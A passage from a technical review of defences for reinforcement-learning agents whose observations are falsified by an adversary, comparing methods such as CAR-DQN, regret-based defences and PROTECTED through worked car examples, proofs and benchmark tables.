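|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,334 | 2,256 | 2,869 |
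| Walker2d | 2,137 | 2,619 | 3,134 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,669 | 4,228 | 4,439 |
| Ant | 2,689 | 3,229 | 3,617 |
| Humanoid | 1,573 | 2,017 | 2,736 |

GRAD's lead over the better of the other two ranges from 5 per cent in HalfCheetah to 36 per cent in Humanoid. Memory can't explain its lead over ATLA, because both use the same 64-unit LSTM, but longer training might. GRAD trained for 10 million steps in the three easier tasks and 20 million in Ant and Humanoid, whereas the ATLA agents trained for 2 million or 10 million, depending on task difficulty. Without a comparison at equal training length, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the population.

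Adversarial training remains one of the most widely studied defences, according to *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), and some recent work tries to improve the training. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) adapts alternating training to methods that reuse old experience. Earlier versions used methods that learn from fresh episodes, because the adversary needs to learn from the behaviour of a fixed agent.

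*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that attacks that are too strong can make a task unsolvable and leave the agent nothing to learn from, while weak ones produce little robustness. An attack that overwhelms a feed-forward agent in training may be about right for a recurrent one, so a fair measurement of memory's value would tune the attack for each agent.

### Testing with an adversary that remembers

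The worst adversary for an agent with memory may need memory too. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues allowed for this by giving the learned adversary an LSTM whenever they tested an LSTM agent.

The LSTM adversary did not find the worst case for four of the twelve LSTM agents, because an older attack that relies on a learned value function reduced their returns more. In Walker2d, for example, the older attack reduced the return of the LSTM agent with ATLA to 3,219, while the LSTM adversary reduced it to 3,463. The true worst-case returns may be lower still.

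Sun and Zheng leave open how to build a strong attacker that manipulates the agent's belief. In the car example, if the car is really at block 6, where turning left is safe, the adversary can report block 6, 7 or 8. Each report keeps block 8 in M, so the pessimistic agent doesn't turn. This suggests that an attacker could plan its reports several steps ahead to keep a dangerous state in M.

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes false observations that are consistent with the agent's observed history, which lets them escape detectors that look for sudden changes.

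An exact test is possible for an agent with a small, finite memory, such as the grid policy, which has eight memory states. An LSTM stores its memory as continuous numbers, so its states can't be checked one by one. The lowest return any adversary has forced on an LSTM agent is only an upper bound on its worst-case value, because a better adversary could force a lower return.

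## Limits on the adversary that restore the classic optimum

Another way to restore an optimal policy is to keep the classic definition and weaken the adversary. In the three-state process, the adversary can make the agent confuse states that call for different actions. Many sensor errors do less harm because they confuse states that call for the same action. For example, a car on a long straight road should drive on whether its receiver places it at block 20 or block 21. If the adversary can cause only errors of this kind, the policy that would be optimal with true observations is again best from every starting state.

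### When confusable states share an optimal action

Let A*(s) be the set of actions that are optimal in state s when the agent sees the true state. Suppose that, for every report ŝ, all the states that the adversary can report as ŝ share an optimal action. Let π* choose such a shared action for each report.

Whatever the adversary reports in state s, π* takes an action from A*(s). Every such action attains the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation, so π* achieves v*(s), the highest value possible with true observations. No policy can achieve more, because any policy and adversary together define a policy in the true process. So W(s; π*) = v*(s) for every state s, and π* is state-robust optimal. The proof also holds when the agent and the adversary both have memory.

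For example, a car drives on a street of five blocks with an exit beyond each end. It moves one block left or right at each step and earns a reward of 1 when it leaves the street. The discount factor is γ = 0.9.

| True block | Possible reports | Optimal move | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | left | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | left | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | either | 0.81 |
| 4 | 4, 5 | right | 0.9 |
| 5 | 4, 5 | right | 1 |

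Report 2 can come from blocks 1, 2 and 3, and moving left is optimal in all of them. Moving right is optimal in every block that report 4 can come from. At block 3 the adversary can decide which exit the car heads for, but both are equally far away, so the car loses nothing.

If the adversary can also report block 3 when the car is at block 2 or 4, the error is still at most one block, but no single move is right for report 3, because the car should go left from block 2 and right from block 4. If the car always goes left on report 3 and starts at block 4, the adversary can report 3 to send it to block 3, then report 4 to send it back. The car then never leaves the street and earns 0. Tossing a coin on report 3 is much safer, guaranteeing about 0.76 from blocks 2 and 4. But always going left on that report guarantees 0.9 from block 2, always going right guarantees 0.9 from block 4, and no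 single policy can guarantee both.

The shared-action condition is also necessary for the agent to lose nothing. Suppose some policy, with or without memory, has a worst-case value of v*(s) from every state s. After a first report ŝ, it must take only actions that are optimal in every state that might have produced ŝ, because otherwise its value from one of those states would be below v*.

### The intrinsic state-adversarial process

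Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that confusable states nearly always do call for the same action. They let Q*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, with true observations throughout. The "intrinsic neighbourhood" of s contains only the permitted reports that have the same optimal actions as s:

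B*(s) = { s′ in B(s) : argmaxₐ Q*(s′, a) = argmaxₐ Q*(s, a) }.

Their "consistency assumption" is that B(s) = B*(s) for every state, which means that the adversary has no harmful lies available. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turn the assumption into a new model, the intrinsic state-adversarial MDP (ISA-MDP). It is an SA-MDP in which harmful lies are forbidden because the adversary must choose its reports from B*(s).

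The definition is stricter than the shared-action condition because it compares whole sets of optimal actions. In the first version of the street, the adversary in an ISA-MDP could not report block 3 as block 2, even though that lie did no damage, because both moves are optimal at block 3 but only one is at block 2.

By Corollary 8 of the 2025 paper, every ISA-MDP has a deterministic, memoryless policy that is state-robust optimal. This is the ordinary Bellman-optimal policy, which picks an action with the highest Q*. It remains optimal under attack because every state the adversary can present as ŝ has the same optimal actions as ŝ.

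Li and colleagues prove it another way, through an operator that updates an estimate Q:

(TQ)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) min over ŝ in B(s′) of Q(s′, argmaxₐ′ Q(ŝ, a′)).

The agent picks the action that looks best at the reported state ŝ and receives the value of that action in the true state s′. The operator is not a contraction, so the usual fixed-point argument doesn't apply. In an ISA-MDP, however, the best action at ŝ under Q* is also best at s′. The minimum over ŝ then has no effect, so the equation becomes the ordinary Bellman equation, which Q* solves. In smooth environments, repeated updates end within 2γεL/(1 − γ) of Q*, or 198εL at γ = 0.99. Here ε is the size of the permitted perturbation, and L depends on how quickly rewards and transitions change between states.

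The paper concludes that making an agent robust need not reduce its performance when nobody attacks it. But an agent can lose nothing to the adversary only if the states the adversary can make it confuse share an optimal action, so the conclusion is very close to the assumption. The practical value of the result depends on how often real problems meet that assumption.

### How rare the exceptions are

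The exceptions are states that have a neighbour within ε where a different action is optimal. A theorem by Li and colleagues shows that every such state lies within ε of a tie between optimal actions or of a jump in Q*. Li and colleagues expect both ties and jumps to be rare in complex tasks. Smooth physics produces no jumps, and in many tasks with sparse rewards the jumps occupy no volume. They therefore estimate that the exceptions fill a tiny volume, about εᵈ in a state space with d dimensions.

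This estimate is too optimistic. The paper proves the rate only when Q* is continuous and there are finitely many ties. Finitely many points can't divide a connected region such as a square, so a single action would have to be optimal everywhere. Where the optimal action changes, the ties form a boundary, and the exceptions fill a strip extending ε on each side. With a straight boundary across a unit square and ε = 0.01, the strip covers 2 per cent of the area, compared with 0.01 per cent for ε².

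With many dimensions, the strip can cover most of the space. The Atari agents in these papers receive images of 84 × 84 pixels, and the adversary may change each pixel's brightness by 1/255 of the full range. Suppose one action were optimal for images with above-average brightness and another for the rest. If each pixel's brightness were uniformly random, the adversary could push about three quarters of all images across the boundary. Real game screens look nothing like random pixels, so the strip's volume can overstate or understate the harm the adversary can do. That harm depends more on how often the agent comes near a boundary and how much reward a wrong action loses there.

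On a road of 1,000 blocks that ends at a junction, the car must turn at the junction and crashes if it turns earlier or drives straight on. If the receiver can be wrong by one block, only the last two blocks have a neighbour that calls for a different action, so 0.2 per cent of the states are exceptions. But every trip passes through both. If a memoryless car turns with probability p on the reports that the two blocks share, it survives the first with probability at most 1 − p and turns at the second with probability at most p, so it can't guarantee success on more than one trip in four. On the five-block street, by contrast, good driving takes the car away from the boundary, so a longer street would make the problem less important.

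The three-state process violates the assumption at every state. In the corresponding ISA-MDP, the adversary can only make the agent mistake S₂ and S₃ for each other. These states share an optimal action, so the ordinary optimal policy keeps its value of 100 from every starting state.

Li and colleagues accept that such cases exist, but they argue that the states involved are exceptional and that the difference between the two models is "negligible" in complex environments. They conclude that the ISA-MDP applies wherever the SA-MDP does. To support this, they show frames from the games Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner before and after an attack. The ball, cars or trucks are in the same place in both frames, so the best action appears to be the same.

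The reply is persuasive for attacks this small. Moving a car on the screen normally changes some pixels by far more than one grey level, so the adversary can't turn one real game screen into another. The altered image still contains enough information to choose the right action, so an agent that chooses wrongly has a badly trained network. But this argument depends on the perturbation set. In the Freeway test by Kaplowitz and colleagues, the adversary could pass off one real screen as another, and it lowered the agent's value even when the agent had memory.

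The assumption fits continuous actions badly. The theorem covers finitely many actions, but a robot chooses how much torque to apply to each joint, and the best amount usually changes a little with every change of position. Neighbouring states therefore rarely share exactly the same optimal action, so the intrinsic neighbourhood may contain little besides the true state. A slightly wrong torque may reduce the return very little, but the theorem does not use that argument.

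### Why the largest error matters

Even if the ordinary optimal policy is already robust, agents trained to find it are fragile. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network trained to estimate Q*, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Li and colleagues trace the fragility to how error is measured in training. Standard training reduces the average error over the states the agent visits, and this average can be small even when the errors in a few states are large.

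Suppose a state is a position between 0 and 1, and one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other everywhere. A network estimates both values correctly except in 50 evenly spaced intervals, each a millionth wide, where it overrates the worse action by 2. The average error is about 0.0001, and without an adversary the agent chooses wrongly at 0.005 per cent of positions. But every position is within 0.01 of one of these intervals, so an adversary that can shift the reported position by up to 0.01 can always make the agent choose wrongly.

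Theorem 5.1 of the 2024 paper shows the same thing with an example in which the optimal action changes at a single boundary. An estimate of Q* can have an arbitrarily small average error and still leave nearly every state open to attack. This remains true if the errors are squared, or raised to any other finite power, before averaging. If the largest error is at most a small δ, the vulnerable states cover only about 2ε plus an amount proportional to δ. The 2ε is the width of the strip around the boundary, where states are vulnerable even with a perfect estimate of Q*.

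A bound on the largest error works because it keeps the best action ranked first. If the best action is worth at least g more than any other, and every estimate is off by less than g/2, the best action still has the highest estimate.

Because Q* is unknown, training uses the Bellman error, the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, in place of the distance to Q*. The largest error in Q is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest Bellman error. At γ = 0.99 and g = 0.1, the Bellman error must be below 0.0005 everywhere to guarantee the right action. Li and colleagues construct a process where a small average Bellman error does not limit the largest error in Q.

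The 2025 paper extends the argument to methods that train a policy directly, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO). These methods move the policy towards an improved one and measure the gap between the two as an average over states. Again, a small average gap can leave every state vulnerable.

These results show that fragile estimates with small average errors exist, but not that training will produce them. Li and colleagues leave the question of how training leads to vulnerable networks to future work.

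### Training on the worst report

No program can find the largest error over all possible game screens, so Li and colleagues approximate it. Their algorithm, Consistent Adversarial Robust DQN (CAR-DQN), repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of stored transitions, each with a true state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′.
2. For each transition, compute the target r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) from the true next state, using an older copy of the network.
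3. Search the permitted reports for the ŝ at which Q(ŝ, a) is furthest from the target, and record that distance as the error.
4. Give each transition a weight proportional to exp(error/λ), and adjust the network to reduce the weighted sum of the errors.

With errors of 1, 2 and 3 and λ = 1, the weights are about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. As λ approaches 0, only the largest error in the batch counts. When λ is infinite, all the errors count equally.

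Step 2 computes its target from a transition that starts at the true state. The exact Bellman error at ŝ would need a transition that starts at ŝ, but the game never runs from ŝ. In a smooth environment, using the true state's target instead adds an error at most proportional to ε.

For step 3, one version of CAR-DQN uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in small steps to increase the error but may miss the worst report. Another version computes an interval guaranteed to contain every output the network could give, but this may overstate the error.

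The experiments can test whether the largest error is what matters. The table shows returns under a PGD attack that can change each pixel by up to 1/255. The methods in the bottom three rows all search for the worst report and differ only in λ.

| Error used in training | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, with true observations | −21.0 | 0.0 | 27 | 0 |
| Average of worst-report errors (λ = ∞) | 20.7 | 30.9 | 1,316 | 36,760 |
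| Weighted towards large errors (λ = 1) | 21.0 | 33.2 | 1,357 | 48,230 |
| Largest error in the batch only (λ → 0) | 21.0 | 31.5 | 1,289 | 24,540 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from searching for the worst report near each state. Averaging the resulting errors over the batch keeps most of the robustness, while using only the largest error halves the RoadRunner return compared with λ = 1. These results support part of the theory, because the search finds narrow errors near a state, but they don't support the stronger claim that training has to minimise the largest error over all states.

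### Results on games and robots

Li and colleagues compared CAR-DQN with three earlier defences. SA-DQN penalises changes in the network's choice of action between nearby reports, RADIAL-DQN trains on bounds for the effect of a perturbation, and WocaR-DQN estimates the worst-case return. All started from the same trained network and continued training for 4.5 million steps. The next table gives mean returns over 50 episodes under the same PGD attack, for the versions that use computed bounds.

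| Game | Ordinary DQN | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | WocaR-DQN | CAR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 0.0 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 31.0 | 33.2 |
| BankHeist | 22 | 1,232 | 1,342 | 1,312 | 1,348 |
| RoadRunner | 0 | 44,960 | 45,990 | 45,636 | 49,456 |

CAR-DQN has a clear lead only in RoadRunner. Its 6-point lead over RADIAL-DQN in BankHeist is about as large as the random variation between sets of 50 episodes. Without an attack, it earned 49,398 in RoadRunner, compared with 41,492 for ordinary DQN, and its returns in the other games were close to those of ordinary DQN. Li and colleagues take the close match between returns with and without attacks as evidence for the consistency assumption. The match shows that this attack rarely changes the trained agent's returns, but it can't show that the optimal actions agree, because nobody knows Q* for these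 games.

The result also depends on the size of the attack. When the adversary could change pixels by 5/255, CAR-DQN's return in RoadRunner fell to 15,592, below RADIAL-DQN's 23,248. In BankHeist, CAR-DQN still beat the other methods, with a return of 1,191. Both attacks in the Atari tests target only the agent's next action, so an adversary that plans ahead might do more damage.

A stricter measure is the share of frames in which computed bounds guarantee that no permitted perturbation changes the action. In RoadRunner at 1/255, this share was 76 per cent for CAR-DQN and 99 per cent for RADIAL-DQN, although CAR-DQN had the higher return.

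For robots, the 2025 paper adapts the method to PPO. The resulting agent, CAR-PPO, was tested against six attacks, including two that train an adversary by reinforcement learning. The table gives its return under the most damaging of the six, next to the results for Zhang and colleagues' recurrent agent from 2021. They tested their agent with the same perturbation sizes but a different set of attacks.

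| Task | Ordinary PPO | Best earlier defence in the 2025 tests | CAR-PPO | LSTM with ATLA and smoothing (2021 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 79 | 1,286 | 1,990 | 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 336 | 1,064 | 4,303 | 3,239 |
| HalfCheetah | −213 | 2,270 | 4,860 | 4,806 |
| Ant | −3,107 | 2,364 | 3,099 | 3,765 |

CAR-PPO outperformed the other defences in Li and colleagues' tests by 31 to 304 per cent, but they did not test the recurrent agent. On the 2021 figures, the recurrent agent does about as well as CAR-PPO in HalfCheetah and better in Ant. This comparison is only rough because the attacks were different.

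The largest improvement, in Walker2d, also depends heavily on λ. The reported agent used λ = 100 and earned a return of 4,303, but the return was only 1,098 with λ = 10 and 1,362 with λ = 1,000, both close to the best earlier defence. A designer who can't test many values of λ against strong attacks may not get the improvement.

### One-to-one reports

Another limit requires each true state to always produce the same report and no two states to share one, regardless of which actions are optimal in them. The reports then only rename the states, and Han and colleagues note in their Proposition 3.3 that a fixed adversary of this kind leaves an ordinary Markov game, which for a single agent is an ordinary MDP.

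In the three-state process, for instance, suppose the adversary always reports S₁ as S₂, S₂ as S₃ and S₃ as S₁. An agent that moves when it sees S₂ and otherwise stays earns 100 from every start. The size of the lies doesn't matter, because the agent can work out the true state from any report.

However, the agent must know or learn the relabelling. If the adversary told the truth instead, the same agent would stay in S₁ forever and earn nothing. No state-robust optimal policy exists even if the adversary must choose at the start between telling the truth throughout and swapping the names of S₁ and S₃ throughout. The proof of Theorem 2.2 still applies because it compares S₁ reported truthfully with S₃ reported as S₁, and both remain possible.

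An agent with memory now loses very little. If the first report is S₂, the agent can stay forever, because that report is true under both relabellings. Otherwise it moves once. If the next report is S₂, it stays. If not, it must be in S₁, so it moves once more and then stays. This policy guarantees 100 from S₁ and S₂ and 99 from S₃, whereas an adversary free to report anything limits every policy to 66.7 from its worst starting state.

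He, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty*, study several agents that may have different rewards, each with an adversary that tries to lower its return. They look for a "robust equilibrium", in which no agent or adversary can gain, from any state, by changing only its own policy. They prefer this to a maximin policy because agents with different interests have no single team return to maximise. The paper's proof that a robust equilibrium exists requires one-to-one reports, according to Han and colleagues.

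Requiring one-to-one reports is not enough to guarantee a state-robust optimal policy. The three-state process has none, and so no robust equilibrium, even when the adversary can only choose between the two relabellings. In the Bellman equation of He and colleagues, the agent chooses its best response separately at each true state, which is possible only if the agent can tell from the report which state it is in. The agent can do this when the relabelling is fixed and known, but may not be able to when the adversary can switch to another.

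Many ordinary sensor faults are not one-to-one. A frozen GPS receiver reports the same position wherever the car goes, and one that rounds to the nearest block gives the same reading for every position in that block.

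## Regret and sets of undominated policies

A maximin policy maximizes reward under the worst attack that the perturbation sets allow, so it may earn much less than is possible when the attack is weak or absent. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why real attacks may fall short of the worst case. An attacker may first have to get past a protected sensor, which limits how often and how strongly it can interfere, and the most damaging attack is hard to compute. The difference can be large because false observations do more damage as they accumulate over an episode, as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* points out.

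Suppose a designer must choose between two policies for a delivery car. The bold policy relies on the receiver, while the cautious one keeps the car on wide, slow streets.

| Policy | Return with true reports | Return under attack | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Bold | 100 | 40 | 10 |

The maximin choice is the cautious policy, which guarantees 50, while the bold policy guarantees only 40. The last column shows each policy's regret, which is how far it falls short of the better of the two policies against the same adversary. The cautious policy's regret is 40 when the reports are true, and the bold policy's is only 10 under attack, so a designer who minimises the largest regret chooses the bold policy. If the car may draw its policy at random each day, choosing the bold one with probability 0.8 limits the expected regret to 8 against either adversary.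 The maximin choice is still to be cautious every day, even when randomising is allowed.

### Regret against the policy's own return

Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2023), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, use a different benchmark. They compare each policy with itself. If the agent receives the report ŝ when the true state is s, its regret is

V(ŝ; π) − V(s; π, ν),

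where V(ŝ; π) is the value the policy would have if this report and all later ones were true. Their target is the policy whose largest regret over all adversaries, measured at the first report, is smallest. The definition needs an adversary that never gives two states the same report, because otherwise ŝ doesn't determine s.

This benchmark reverses the choice in the table. An attack lowers the bold policy's return by 60 and the cautious policy's by 10, so the cautious policy has less regret. A car that never leaves the depot does even better, with no regret, because its return is 0 with or without an attack.

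The same thing happens in the three-state process when the first report is S₁. Always staying would earn 0 if the report were true and could only earn more if it were false. Its largest regret is therefore 0, which is the lowest possible because every policy has a regret of exactly 0 when the adversary is truthful. The fair coin also has a regret of 0, but it earns 50. An agent that never sees the true state can thus minimize its largest regret, but it may do so by choosing a policy that earns less when the reports are true.

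Measuring regret against a fixed benchmark avoids the problem. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), which concerns motion planning rather than false observations, uses a reference planner that faces the same attack and never changes. Minimising regret is then the same as maximising the trained planner's return under the attack. Subtracting the reference planner's return can also make training less noisy, because some scenes are hard for both planners.

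### The quantity the agent is trained on

In a finite SA-MDP, some memoryless policy minimises the regret of Belaire and colleagues at a given first report, by the same continuity argument as for maximin policies. They don't try to compute it, because there are too many adversaries to check, the largest regret has no Bellman equation, and estimating its gradient would require simulating many attacked episodes. They minimise an approximation instead, which they call cumulative contradictory expected regret (CCER):

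C(ŝ) = R(ŝ, a) − min over s in N(ŝ) of R(s, a) + γ Σ p(ŝ′ | ŝ, a) C(ŝ′).

Here a is the action the policy takes on ŝ, and N(ŝ) contains the states close enough to ŝ that the adversary could have reported them as ŝ. The first two terms give the most reward the agent could lose at this step through a false report. The last term covers later steps as if the report had been true, so training needs no adversary.

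CCER is the total cost in an ordinary MDP, and Belaire and colleagues prove that it has the structure that step-by-step methods need. The theorem about ordinary MDPs then guarantees a memoryless policy that minimises CCER from every report. This policy is optimal in the classic sense, except that it optimises CCER instead of return.

The paper gives no bound linking CCER to regret, and regret can be large even when CCER is small. Suppose an adversary can make the agent confuse two junctions, A and B, but can't falsify observations anywhere else. At A, turning left leads to a place that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and turning right leads to a dead end. At B, the directions are reversed. At either junction, the agent can instead take a detour to a place that gives a reward of 0.6 per step. The junctions themselves give no reward, and γ = 0.99.

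An agent that follows the reports earns 99 if they are true and 0 if the adversary swaps them. An agent that takes the detour earns 59.4 in both cases. Yet CCER is 0 for both policies, because it counts only the reward lost at the moment when the adversary falsifies a report, and here the loss comes later.

In the three-state process, minimising CCER produces a policy that gets no reward even when every report is true. Each action gives a reward of 0 in at least one state, so the minimum in the formula is always 0 and CCER equals the ordinary return. The policy that minimises it stays in S₁ and moves in S₂ and S₃.

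One version of the method therefore maximises the ordinary value minus β times CCER. In the three-state process, this objective equals (1 − β) times the ordinary value, so any β below 1 gives the ordinary optimal policy, which has a worst-case value of 0. At the junctions, the method favours following the reports for every β.

### Tests of the regret-based defence

Belaire and colleagues built three versions of their defence. RAD-DRN estimates the CCER of each action, and RAD-PPO trains a policy directly. RAD-CHT trains in rounds, preparing in each round for a mixture of the adversaries from earlier rounds. The table gives mean scores in a motorway-driving simulator against two attackers, one that learns to reduce the agent's return and one that uses PGD.

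| Method | No attack | Learned attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL | 28.6 | 2.4 | 15.0 |
| WocaR | 21.5 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| RAD-DRN | 24.9 | 22.7 | 18.8 |
| RAD-PPO | 21.0 | 20.6 | 20.0 |
| RAD-CHT | 21.8 | 21.1 | 21.5 |

The defence aims to reduce the harm from successful attacks rather than how often attacks succeed. In one set of attacks timed to do the most damage, the attacker changed RADIAL's action in 5 per cent of attempts and RAD-CHT's in 60 per cent, but RADIAL scored 4.2 and RAD-CHT scored 20.1. The comparison uses only six to eight attempted attacks per method.

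The advantage was smaller on simulated robots. In Walker2d, RAD-PPO earned 3,922 against an attack designed to change its action as much as possible, compared with 3,928 for WocaR. In Pong, RAD-DRN scored only 14 under both attacks, while WocaR scored at least 18.7. Belaire and colleagues attribute the Pong result to the game's sparse and similar rewards, which is consistent with the junction example.

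These scores probably overstate robustness, because the attackers could alter only every second observation in the driving tests and every fifth in the Atari games. The attacks were limited in this way to avoid so many critical failures that the methods would be hard to compare.

### Adversarial counterfactual error

Most adversaries can give several states the same report, so the agent can't work back from the report to a single true state. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, replace that state with a belief β̂ over the states that could have produced the report. The adversarial counterfactual error (ACoE) is

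V(ŝ; π) − U(β̂; π),

where U is the policy's value under attack, averaged over the belief. The benchmark is again the policy's own value without an attack, so a policy that earns nothing can still have an error of 0. For this reason they maximise the unattacked return at the same time.

Training uses a surrogate, the cumulative ACoE:

D(ŝ, β̂) = R(ŝ, a) − R(β̂, a) + γ E[ D(ŝ′, β̂′) ].

R(β̂, a) is the average reward for action a over the belief, so the surrogate counts the average immediate loss where CCER counts the largest. Unlike CCER, it comes with a bound. Theorem 3.2 states that the surrogate differs from the ACoE by at most

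γKΞ/(1 − γ),

where K is the policy's highest value and Ξ limits how much the distribution of the next observation can differ between the two cases. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, K can be as large as 100, which makes the bound 9,900Ξ. The error itself can never exceed 100, so the bound can be uninformative unless Ξ is about 1 per cent or less. In a deterministic process, a single lie about the next state is enough to make Ξ equal to 1.

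A second theorem gives a better bound for smooth problems. It replaces Ξ with the distance between the possible next observations, and K with the rate at which the policy's value changes from one state to the next. Neither bound is useful at the junctions, because the surrogate is 0 there whatever the agent does, even though the agent can lose 99 by following the reports.

For robots, Belaire and colleagues don't compute the belief by Bayes' rule, which would require knowing how the robot's state changes. Their better method, A3B, works from the current report alone:

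1. Sample ten states close to the report.
2. For each state, search for the false report that would change the policy's action probabilities most.
3. Give the state a score, which is the change that the actual report would cause, divided by the change that this most damaging report would cause.
4. Weight each state in proportion to e raised to its score.

The method assumes that an attacker would rarely send a weak lie when it had a stronger one. However, if the search in step 2 succeeds, every score lies between 0 and 1, so no state can have more than e (about 2.7) times the weight of another. A true report would cause no change, so the method always gives the reported state the lowest possible score and treats honesty as the least likely explanation, even when nobody is attacking.

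Proposition 4.1 gives a Bellman equation for the smallest cumulative ACoE that treats reports as the states of an MDP. Under attack, the next report also depends on the hidden true state, and in A3B the belief changes whenever the policy does. The proposition therefore doesn't show that training has a fixed optimum.

### Policies that no mixture beats against every attacker

Instead of choosing one compromise policy, Liu and colleagues prepare several and let the agent learn which to use. Their method, PROTECTED, draws a policy πᵗ at the start of each episode t, and the adversary picks a policy νᵗ. After T episodes the regret is

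max over π of Σₜ [ V(b; π, νᵗ) − V(b; πᵗ, νᵗ) ],

where V(b; π, ν) is the expected total reward over the H steps of an episode, without discounting. The benchmark is the best single policy for the attacks that actually occurred. That policy also sees only the reports, so an agent that knew the attacks in advance could match it without ever seeing the true state.

An agent may take far too long to learn about the attacks, though. Suppose a car passes 20 signs, each pointing left or right at random, and earns a reward of 1 at the end only if it has taken every correct turn. The adversary swaps left and right at certain steps, using the same secret schedule in every episode, and hides whether the car has already gone wrong. The agent learns from each episode only whether its guess was entirely right, and there are about a million possible schedules, so it needs about half a million episodes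 on average to find the right one. Liu and colleagues use a similar example to prove that no method can always keep regret low within a number of episodes polynomial in the size of the problem. They note that the result may not apply when nearby states have similar rewards and transitions.

They therefore compare the agent only with the policies in a finite set. To choose the set, they call a policy dominated if some mixture of the other policies in the set does at least as well against every attacker. For the car in the first table, a third policy that earned 75 with true reports and 46 under attack would be dominated, because using the bold policy 40 per cent of the time and the cautious one otherwise earns 76 and 46.

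This differs from being undominated across starting states, a property that maximin policies have when b gives every state a positive probability. That comparison uses each policy's value against its own worst adversary from each starting state. If the figures in the car's table held from every starting state, the cautious policy would dominate the bold one across starts, because its worst-case value is 50 and the bold policy's is 40. The bold policy would still be undominated across attackers, because it does better when the reports are true. In the three-state process, always staying is undominated across starts, but if the agent always starts in S₁, "move once, then stay" does better against every attacker.

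### Building the set

PROTECTED starts with one policy and adds others one at a time. Each new policy should have the largest possible advantage over the best mixture of the existing ones against some attacker:

max over π of min over mixtures ω of max over ν of [ V(b; π, ν) − V(b; ω, ν) ].

In the car example, the bold policy comes first because it has the highest return against any attacker. The cautious policy comes next because it earns 10 more under attack. The process stops when the best new policy's advantage is at most a tolerance δ. By Theorem 4.10, this happens after finitely many additions, and whatever the attacker does, some policy in the set is then within δ of the best possible.

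Liu and colleagues train a new policy and an attacker together. The attacker looks for the situation where the new policy has the greatest advantage over the existing policies, rather than simply trying to lower the agent's reward. Training takes about twice as long as with earlier methods.

The set may need exponentially many policies. If the car with the swapped signs earns 1 for each correct turn, instead of being rewarded only at the end, each of the 2ᴴ possible schedules needs its own policy. Theorem 4.11 shows that with fewer than 2ᴴ policies, the best one in the set falls at least 1/4 short against some attacker.

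A small set of policies can fall short by far more than a quarter of a reward. Against a random schedule, any single policy gets half the turns right on average. The best of five does little better, averaging at most about 528 correct turns over 1,000 steps, so under some schedule all five must get more than 470 turns wrong. Robots that move smoothly may need far fewer policies than this process does.

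### Choosing a policy online

The agent chooses among its K policies with EXP3, a standard algorithm for repeated choices where the agent sees only the reward of the option it picked:

1. Draw a policy from the current probabilities and use it for a whole episode.
2. Divide the episode's total reward by the probability of having drawn that policy, and add the result to the policy's running score. The division makes up for the episodes when the agent didn't draw it.
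3. Recompute the probabilities so that policies with higher scores become more likely.

If each step pays between 0 and 1, the expected regret per episode is at most

2H √(K log K / T) + δ.

For five policies and 800 episodes, the first term is about 0.2H, or a fifth of the most any policy could earn. Reducing it to 1 per cent of H would take about 320,000 episodes with five policies and about 280 million with 1,024. Adding policies makes δ smaller but increases the number of episodes needed to choose among them.

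### Returns under fixed and changing attacks

Liu and colleagues tested a set of five policies on simulated robots and allowed up to 800 episodes for adaptation. The next table compares PROTECTED with the best of three earlier defences, both without an attack and under PA-AD, the strongest attack they used. The "earlier, with choice" column shows the results of using EXP3 to choose among those three defences.

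| Task | No attack: best earlier | No attack: PROTECTED | PA-AD: best earlier | PA-AD: earlier, with choice | PA-AD: PROTECTED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 3,652 | 2,579 | 2,627 | 2,896 |
| Walker2d | 4,178 | 6,319 | 2,722 | 3,158 | 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,289 | 7,095 | 4,269 | 4,328 | 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 | 5,769 | 3,164 | 3,246 | 4,312 |

Letting the agent choose among the earlier defences helped only a little, so most of PROTECTED's advantage comes from the policies in its set. The large Walker2d result is uncertain because another table in the paper gives 4,239 instead of 5,803. The paper also gives 4,239 for the best WocaR-PPO agent, so the lower figure may be a copying error.

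PROTECTED did better even under the strong attack, although the earlier defences are designed specifically for the worst case. Liu and colleagues suggest that those defences often get stuck at a locally optimal policy, and that searching for policies that behave differently from one another avoids this. In Hopper and HalfCheetah, the best of 21 WocaR-PPO agents did slightly better than the best PROTECTED agent, but the median WocaR-PPO agent did worse.

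The tests of changing attacks switched PA-AD on and off in Ant, either at regular intervals or at random. PROTECTED's average return stayed above those of two earlier defences at every switching rate tested, and the probabilities of its policies shifted as the attack started and stopped. The paper reports these results as curves rather than exact returns.

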